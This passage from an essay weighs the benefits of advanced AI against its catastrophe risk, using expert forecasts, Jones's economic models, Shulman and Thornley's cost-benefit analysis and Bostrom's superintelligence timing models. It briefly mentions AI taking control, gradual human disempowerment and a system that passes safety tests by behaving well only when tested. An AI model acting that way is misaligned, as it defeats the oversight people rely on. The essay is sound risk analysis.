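In April and May 2026 the panel's eighth survey asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 42.0% of the public. These answers don't settle whether the risk is worth taking. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster can still predict a positive effect, because that is the more likely result.

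In the tenth survey, in June and July 2026, the panel forecast how large the benefits would be. The table combines these forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, with the panel's estimates of catastrophe.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 | 95 |
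| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert expected that, with rapid AI progress, rich economies would grow by 5% in 2050, more than double their recent rate, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. Growth in developing countries would stay close to 6%, far below Amodei's 20%. Forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 out of 10, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Some thought the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that people would lose their sense of purpose.

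The panel's rapid scenario is close to what Amodei assumes. Under it, the experts expected a life expectancy of 95 by the end of the century, while Amodei considers a lifespan of 150 possible within a decade or so. The panel has underestimated AI progress before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030, and that a model reached it soon after the survey closed. The forecasts of benefits already assume rapid AI progress, so that mistake doesn't make them too low, but the experts could still be wrong about what such AI would do for medicine.

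### How quickly could people put AI to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to ignore extinction forecasts, also doubt that AI will bring sudden benefits. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. A new AI method changes the economy only after companies turn it into useful products and people reorganise their work around them, which usually takes decades. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

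They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was using the doctors' own conclusions. Learning what works for people or whole economies also often requires experiments on them, and societies will limit how much anyone can speed those up.

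Unlike a dynamo, the AI that Amodei has in mind could help redesign the workplaces that use it. He accepts that clinical trials, missing data and human institutions would hold it back at first, but expects it to find ways around many of these limits. For example, it might develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or help improve the trial system. Medicine also has an advantage over many other technologies, because people generally use new drugs once they are available.

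This reply is strong for work done on computers and weaker where the delay comes from laws, distrust or how fast a disease progresses. Faster adoption may also reduce people's control. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that companies will be tempted to let AI systems complete larger tasks without human involvement, which makes the systems harder to understand and oversee. If adoption speeds up because AI systems take over decisions people used to make, the result starts to resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

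### Why great benefits and great dangers go together

An AI system that could end ageing would probably have to plan years of research, run laboratories, write software and coordinate huge numbers of copies of itself. Those abilities would also help it to take control. Current models already combine useful and dangerous skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports record results in mathematics and science for the model of the same name. That model also meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It can find unknown software flaws, which is useful both to defenders who want to repair them and to attackers who want to exploit them. Similarly, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses protein design among abilities relevant to biological misuse.

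Narayanan and Kapoor treat benefits and dangers consistently, since they expect both to arrive slowly, and so does Amodei, who expects both to be enormous. Someone who expects immense benefits but only a tiny risk needs a reason, such as evidence that very capable AI is easy to control. Someone who expects a large risk but small benefits also needs a reason, and a plausible one is that new medicines must pass trials and reach patients, while someone attacking computer networks needs nobody's approval.

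How risks are paired with benefits can change a calculation a great deal. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out modest or transformative. If it is modest, success is worth 60 on the scale of the running example and the probability of extinction is 2%. If it is transformative, success is worth 100 and the probability of extinction is 40%. Proceeding then has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.98 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 100, or 59.4. An analyst who combined the small risk with the large benefit would get 98, and one who combined the large risk with the small benefit would get 36, which is below the value of halting, 50. Multiplying the average benefit by the average chance of survival also gives too high a value, 63.2.

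### Benefits that do not need superintelligence

Delaying more advanced AI would deprive people only of benefits they could not get, or could not get as soon, without it. Rentosertib and MAI-DxO already exist, and a ban on training more capable general systems need not stop anyone from testing or using them. Specialised programs such as RFdiffusion can also keep improving. Many deaths have causes other than a shortage of intelligence. The panel expected about 850,000 fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, and many forecasters blamed the remaining deaths on poverty and poor health systems. An end to ageing might depend on more advanced AI, because nobody has shown that existing or narrower systems could achieve it.

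More of the possible benefits may come to depend on general models rather than specialised ones. 凤凰网 reports that on a computer-based test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. If general models keep overtaking specialised ones, delaying them will hold back more of those benefits.

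Narrower AI makes both halting and delay more valuable in the running example. Suppose it raises the value of a world without advanced AI from 50 to 60, and the value of a delayed success from 80 to 85 because fewer people go without treatment in the meantime. Proceeding is then best only if p is below about 26% rather than 33%, and halting is best if p is above about 59% rather than 75%.

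## How much extinction risk does economic cost-benefit analysis accept?

The running example assumes that a world without advanced AI is worth half as much as a flourishing one with it. Economists prefer to derive such a number from how people already trade money against danger. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried this for AI. He finds that the largest extinction risk worth taking ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and whether AI also makes lives longer.

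### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a society will pay for small risk reductions that together save one expected life. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they can expect one fewer death, so the value is the $10 million they paid in total. Researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to take a dangerous job. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

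In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts by valuing the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old American's life at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average US consumption is about $40,000 per person a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. This ratio normally rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of comfortable life matters more.

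### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, society has an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability d of extinction in each year of use. Society can switch it off at any time. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. If death has a utility of 0, the best T is the one that maximises

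e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of use adds g × u′(c) × c in utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also costs d × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It's worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/d

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If g is 10% and d is 1%, society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Population size and the time discount rate don't affect the answer, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

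v is 6 today, and how much richer people must become before it reaches 10 depends on curvature (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones uses the utility function u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when gamma is 1, and chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 at today's consumption, which the table sets at 1.

| Curvature | v(c) | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
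| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For v to rise by 4, log c must rise by 4, which means consumption must grow 55-fold. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Society would be accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for living standards 55 times as high. By comparison, output per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

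With curvature 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level, so society stops after four and a half years.

If d is 2% instead of 1%, the AI should never be used, because v is already 6, above the target g/d of 5. Even with log utility, the accepted risk falls from 33% to zero as d rises from 1% to 1.67%. Jones made up both values of d, and nobody can estimate the real one nearly that precisely.

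The acceptable risk also depends on people's circumstances. At curvature 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average (7 × 0.5 − 1). That person would want to start the AI at any d below 4%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that poorer countries may be more willing to gamble for this reason, and that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

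Curvature matters just as much in a different model. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that AI brings very fast growth but is certain to cause extinction at a known date, and ask how far off that date must be for the AI to be worth building. With 30% growth and time discounting of 3% a year, the answer is 42 years with log utility, 196 years with curvature 1.5 and 379 years with curvature 2.

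### Why infinite wealth is a small prize

When curvature is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With curvature 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That gives 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that, and 7 at infinite consumption. Because infinite consumption makes a year of life only a sixth better, a gamble between it and extinction is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 1/7, about 14%.

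Jones's second model lowers that limit by allowing for growth without AI. Consumption grows by 2% a year anyway, so later generations would get much of the gain without taking the risk. In this model the extinction risk comes once, when society adopts the AI. About 1% of people die each year from other causes, and time discounting, net of births, is another 1%, so future utility loses weight at 2% a year. With curvature 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption is

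1/7 × 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02) = 7.1%

where the fraction 0.02/0.02 is ordinary growth divided by that 2%.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If utility has a curvature of 1 (log utility) or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and I think it is a good reason not to use log utility here. Growiec and Prettner also prefer a curvature above 1, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. But they warn that how a person spreads consumption over a lifetime may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

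These cutoffs apply to a gamble that society takes once. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) considers a society that applies them at several turning points. Ten gambles, each with a 7.1% risk of extinction, would leave humanity with less than a 50% chance of survival, even though each one looked acceptable when it was taken.

### Why longer lives raise the accepted risk

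The last two columns of the table show the acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At curvature 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

The limit on utility from consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life. With fewer deaths, the discount rate on future utility falls from 2% to 1.5% a year, which makes the whole future worth a third more. A 75% chance of that future has the same expected value as the certainty of the original one, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about 25%, regardless of the curvature of utility. Greater wealth raises that figure by a few percentage points.

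Surprisingly, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk further. Jones lowers time discounting until future utility loses weight at 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The future with AI is then worth about 11 times as much as the future without it, and a risk of 91% is acceptable even at curvature 3. But if AI brings infinite wealth without reducing deaths, the same change lowers the acceptable risk at curvature 3 from 2.6% to 0.9%.

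Part of the 91% comes from counting additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. A blog post by harsimony tries different ways of valuing population and gets cutoffs from 8% to 52%, so the acceptable risk depends heavily on the value given to people not yet born.

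The model also gives a person's 150th year the same value as the 30th, apart from time discounting, and a life expectancy of 200 years is optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast that rapid AI progress would bring a life expectancy of 95 instead of 79 and growth of 5% a year. If AI immediately brought only those gains, and Jones's death rate fell in the same proportion, the acceptable risk at curvature 2 would be about 12%.

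### Growth without AI, and time for safety work

In Jones's first model the economy stops growing when society switches the AI off, which makes using it look better than it should. Suppose instead that consumption grows at a rate g₀ without AI, and that time discounting is r. With log utility, the rule for when to stop becomes

v(c) = (g − g₀)/d − g₀/r

The first term is smaller because AI adds only the difference between the two growth rates. The second term appears because extinction now destroys a future in which people would have become richer even without AI. With g at 10%, d at 1%, g₀ at 2% and r at 4%, the target for v falls from 10 to 7.5. Society then uses the AI for 15 years rather than 40 and accepts a total risk of 14% rather than 33%. If r is 1%, the target is 6 and there is no reason to start. With curvature 2, starting is worthwhile only if r is above 7%.

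Jones points out that the risk may also fall during a delay if society invests in safety, in which case it might be best to wait until it stops falling. The running example can show how much this matters if the delay lasts ten years and the invented values of 50 and 80 are replaced with values from Jones's second model, using curvature 2 and infinite consumption. The example still assumes that safety work finds a fix half the time when AI is dangerous.

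| What AI brings | Value of halting | Value of success after ten years | Proceed is best | Delay is best | Halt is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite consumption | 93 | 98 | p below 5% | p from 5% to 10% | p above 10% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 70 | 94 | p below 12% | p from 12% to 51% | p above 51% |

If AI brings only wealth, waiting ten years reduces the value of success by about 2%, because people already enjoy six-sevenths of the highest possible utility while they wait. If AI also halves the death rate, waiting reduces it by about 6%. In that case, Jones's comparison of AI now with no AI favours AI at any risk up to 30%, but waiting is better than either option at risks between 12% and 30%. These results depend on the invented 50% chance of a fix.

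### How much is prevention worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* treats the risk as something to accept or refuse. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. If the risk from AI is at least that large, similar spending might be reasonable. Jones doesn't rely on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

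A more direct argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the money removed the whole risk, it would be worth spending 5% to 10% of income a year for 10 to 20 years.

It probably wouldn't, so Jones multiplies three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The first is a guess that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of itself. The second is 1%. The third is 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. The product is

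0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or roughly 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, the risk is again 1%, and it arrives after ten years. Spending can at most halve it, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The model gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the spending to 29.5% of GDP.

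Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, optimal spending falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Either change alone is sufficient.

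The 15.8% figure looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each American about $134,000 but lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units, since the model measures income over ten years but values life as a multiple of one year's consumption.

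Dividing the value of life by ten corrects this, and in Jones's formula it has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best spending for a 1% risk is then zero, as Jones finds for a 0.1% risk. The 8.3% of GDP that Jones recommends for a 0.5% risk becomes the recommendation for a 5% risk, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The rough product also falls, from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year over ten years, and in most of the simulations the best spending would probably be zero.

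In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a much smaller programme of $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, as straightforward to justify. That is about $300 per American, so at $10 million per life it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in 100,000. Under the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, the programme would not achieve even that, but those assumptions are for spending on an enormous scale. The first few billion dollars could reduce the risk far more per dollar if safety researchers have cheap and useful projects that lack funding.

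### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue for doing more to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use only the methods that American agencies already apply to roads and pollution. They combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to get a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

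They then list measures that the US government could fund, including prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million per life and a discount rate of 7% a year, saving these lives is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans alive today, which exceeds the cost of the measures even if benefits to everyone else are ignored.

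They regard a reduction of 0.5 points as more realistic. With that reduction, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. They call that a low bar. The bar for AI spending alone could be much lower, because they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their most cautious assumptions, that spending is worth its cost if it prevents a global catastrophe in 1 of every 65,000 worlds.

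Their conclusion supports prevention that costs each citizen a modest amount, but it doesn't establish whether a government should halt AI development, which would cost far more.

### Does the value of a statistical life apply to extinction?

This value comes from how people deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000, and it can't simply be scaled up to larger risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding certain death would cost $10 million, which hardly anyone has, so people pay less per unit of risk as the risk gets larger. Jones's spending model accounts for this because each remaining dollar matters more as people give up more of their income.

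When people are asked to accept a risk in return for money, simple multiplication instead understates how much they need. Multiplying a 14% risk of death by a $10 million value of life gives $1.4 million. But the earlier calculation showed that with curvature 2, even infinite wealth would only just compensate for that risk.

At the other extreme, some writers lower the value of life when the probability is tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on experiments that might destroy the Earth, rejects this adjustment, which Richard Posner had used in an earlier analysis of catastrophes. It argues that a life isn't worth less just because people may respond oddly to small probabilities. It values each life at $5 million, which for 6 billion people puts the loss from extinction at $30 quadrillion. That is hundreds of times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay it, and the figure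 makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability.

Another problem is that extinction kills everyone at once. *The A.I. Dilemma* treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that agreeing with them would lower the acceptable risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that a risk-averse society should not judge a possible global catastrophe by expected deaths alone. If an experiment would be unacceptable because it was sure to kill some number of people, an experiment that risks a catastrophe with the same expected number of deaths is at least as unacceptable.

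Growiec and Prettner (2025) give an evolutionary version of this argument in *The Paradox of Doom*. They point out that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction kills the children too. Wages for dangerous jobs reflect the pay workers want for risking their own lives, not the lives of everyone they know. This seems to me the strongest reason to think that the usual value of a statistical life is too low for extinction.

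The same paper offers an explanation of why governments spend so little on prevention. The more likely extinction is, the less reason people have to invest in a future they may not see, and that includes investing in preventing extinction. If people's saving and borrowing reflect a fear of extinction, an analyst who takes a discount rate from their behaviour will undervalue prevention most when the danger is greatest.

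### Who knows whether the spending works?

In slides, Jones calls the analysis "incomplete so far" because it lacks an estimate of how effective mitigation is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, confirms that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan instead infers a figure from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The group puts the chance of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control, at 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% under a strict safety regime. If that regime works like a 12-month pause, then a month of ordinary safety research must remove about 8.3% of all later danger. This estimate is far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, but it is derived from forecasters' opinions about how much safety work reduces risk, which is what it is meant to measure.

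Gan then asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research really is. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the danger below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the inferred figure, no policy can do both. If it is at least 69% as productive, one policy that works is for the company to spend a year using all its computing power for safety, then resume development on the original schedule, a year late. At 69%, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years.

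Gan's scenario also casts doubt on Jones's assumption that d is constant from year to year. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 months of an 18-month period, as the systems become much more capable. A society following Jones's rule would need to know d in advance, because it could learn little from a year of safe use about the danger of the next few months.

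## Does delaying superintelligence cost more lives than it saves?

In Jones's models, longer lives justify far more extinction risk than greater wealth does. Many of the 170,000 people who die every day have diseases that superintelligence might cure, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. But delay could also save lives if it gives researchers time to make a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom bases his analysis on longer lives and takes a person-affecting view, working out how long a delay is worthwhile for people alive today.

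### Russian roulette or surgery?

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition, such as severe heart disease that may leave the patient only months to live. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would give them many healthy years. They could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. In this analogy, the disease stands for ordinary mortality, which affects everyone.

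The simplest version of the model has two options: launch superintelligence now, with a probability x that it kills everyone immediately, or never launch it. People have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, at a death rate of about 0.07% a year. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means that x must be below 97%. More generally, it must satisfy

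x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk, same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for AI that adds only 20 years. The median expert on the forecasting panel expected rapid AI progress to add 16 years to American life expectancy by 2100. If everyone gained 16 years immediately, the threshold would be 29%.

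These thresholds only compare launching now with never launching. At a risk of 97%, launching now gives an average of 42 years (3% of 1,400), barely more than the 40 from never launching, and launching later might be better than either.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Suppose safety research lowers the risk at a rate of k a year, so that a starting risk of p₀ falls to p₀e^(−kt) after t years. Meanwhile people die at the rate m₀. If the launch comes at time t, life expectancy is

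E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years they would live afterward.

When the risk has fallen to p, each further year of waiting adds a year of ordinary life, plus kp/m₁ years because the launch is safer. It costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years because some people die before they can benefit. The gain and the loss are equal when

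p = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

With k at 0.1, waiting stops helping once the risk falls to about 19.4%. Launching at that risk gives an expected 1,128 years of life (80.6% of 1,400). Waiting another year would lose 2.5% of that, or about 28 years. It would also add about 27 years by lowering the risk, plus one year of ordinary life. The gain and loss are about equal, so there is no longer any reason to wait.

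A starting risk of 50% takes about 9.5 years to fall to 19.4%. Waiting that long gives a life expectancy of about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the same rule, rearranged. The paper's answer is 9.4 years because it uses a risk that falls by 10% every year, which makes k 0.105.

The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's tables favour launching at once if the risk falls by 1% a year or less, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, and about one year at 99%. Waits of several decades are best only if the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. (A reader who reprogrammed the model found an error in one of these cases. A 95% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 31.4 years, not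 14.3.)

If people live very long lives after a successful launch, the exact length hardly affects the timing. Even if they lived forever, the risk threshold for waiting would rise only from 19.4% to 20%. But if a successful launch gave them only 60 more years, compared with 40 without it, the threshold would fall to 6.7%, and a starting risk of 50% would justify waiting about 20 years.

Bostrom cites an earlier model, published by Binder in 2021, in which the goal is humanity's survival rather than saving individual lives. The danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. If this background risk is m a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing by only that percentage a year. This happens when the risk from AI has fallen to m/(k + m), where k is the yearly rate at which that risk declines. If m is 0.1%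 and k is again 0.1, the threshold is about 1%, and a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting 39 years. The threshold is much lower than Bostrom's because any one person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is.

### How many lives does a year of delay cost?

Bostrom's timing rule overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a population of 8.2 billion. The model's annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times as many. Its average of 40 remaining years is realistic, but it spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people alive today are fairly young, so most of their deaths will come decades from now.

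Delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to at most 62 million deaths that it could have prevented, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If the risk is 50% and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, to 45%, the delay saves 410 million lives in expectation. It loses 31 million, because an earlier launch would have had a 50% chance of causing extinction and saving nobody. If the risk is 1% and the delay also cuts it by a tenth, the delay saves 8 million lives and loses 61 million.

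Using the actual death rate lowers the threshold in the timing rule from 19% to about 6%. The threshold would rise somewhat during a long wait, as the people alive today grow older. A starting risk of 50% would justify waiting roughly 15 to 20 years rather than nine and a half.

This correction also matters in the running example. If 100 stands for 1,400 years of life, halting is worth about 3. With a ten-year delay at Bostrom's death rate, 22% of people die during the delay and a delayed success is worth about 79, almost the same as the invented value of 80. If safety work still finds a fix half the time, proceeding is best for p below about 35%, and delay is best above that. At the actual death rate, only about 8% of people die during the delay, so a delayed success is worth about 93 and proceeding is best only for p below about 13%. The median answer at the February 2026 summit, 25%, lies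 between these two thresholds, so at that value of p the correction changes the best choice from proceeding to delay.

### Time discounting, quality of life and curvature

Bostrom adds three complications one after another. The table shows the best wait after each addition.

| Model | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year |
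| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% time discounting | 29.1 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With curvature of 0.26 as well | 4.4 years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Time discounting favours waiting because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. With discounting, a successful launch makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

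If life also becomes twice as good, that limit rises to 72% and the best waiting times get shorter. Discounting can then favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%. Even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching at once. With a 3% discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 35%, because it improves the chance of reaching that future.

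Curvature here applies to years of life, not consumption, so its values are not comparable with Jones's. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, and also tries 0.15 and 0.35. At 0.26 and without time discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a longer life only if the longer life gave them at least 102 more years.

Anyone who would refuse that bet has a higher curvature. At 0.8, they would accept the toss only if winning gave them nearly 1,300 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would be 51% instead of 97%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results, but that conclusion assumes estimates from medical decisions also apply to bets over centuries of life.

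### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research might progress much faster once superintelligence is nearly ready, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore separates the period before developers can launch from a deliberate pause afterwards. In one scenario, the first period lasts five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year. During the pause, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that.

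In this scenario, the best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20% at the start of the five years, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. The 1.3-year pause ends exactly when the fast progress does, and by then the risk has fallen only from 50% to about 20%. These results follow from rates that Bostrom chose for illustration, and nobody knows whether a finished system would make safety research so productive.

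Bostrom then supposes that developers could also shorten the first period. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to skip all five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. He summarizes this strategy as "Swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should quickly reach the point where they can launch, then be ready to slow down.

The strategy looks worse when lives are counted at the actual death rate. Launching five years earlier prevents at most 310 million deaths, but the extra six percentage points of risk add about 480 million expected deaths. The earlier launch still comes out ahead in the model because the model uses a higher death rate and because impatience makes an earlier start to a better life more valuable.

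A pause also requires someone able to carry it out. Bostrom thinks a pause would do the least harm if the leading company used up its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new controls and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years in the scenario. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause. Bostrom warns that development might then move to military or secret projects, that enforcement might require oppressive powers, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance dangerously fast once it ended.

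The best pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If launching today carried a risk of 80%, the best pause would be 6.3 years with 3% discounting. It would fall to 2.6 years if the world became more dangerous and the death rate doubled, and rise to 18 years if other medical advances lowered the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, because near-superintelligent systems could quickly help people make weapons, while new medicines would still need trials.

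Developers can use safety test results to decide when to launch, rather than fixing a date in advance. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and who tests the system each time safety work has cut its risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk. If the developer could launch today, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When later safety work is more productive, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because the developer no longer holds back systems that repeatedly pass. Dangerous systems usually fail in this model, but a real one could pass every test by behaving well only while being tested.

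### What the models leave out

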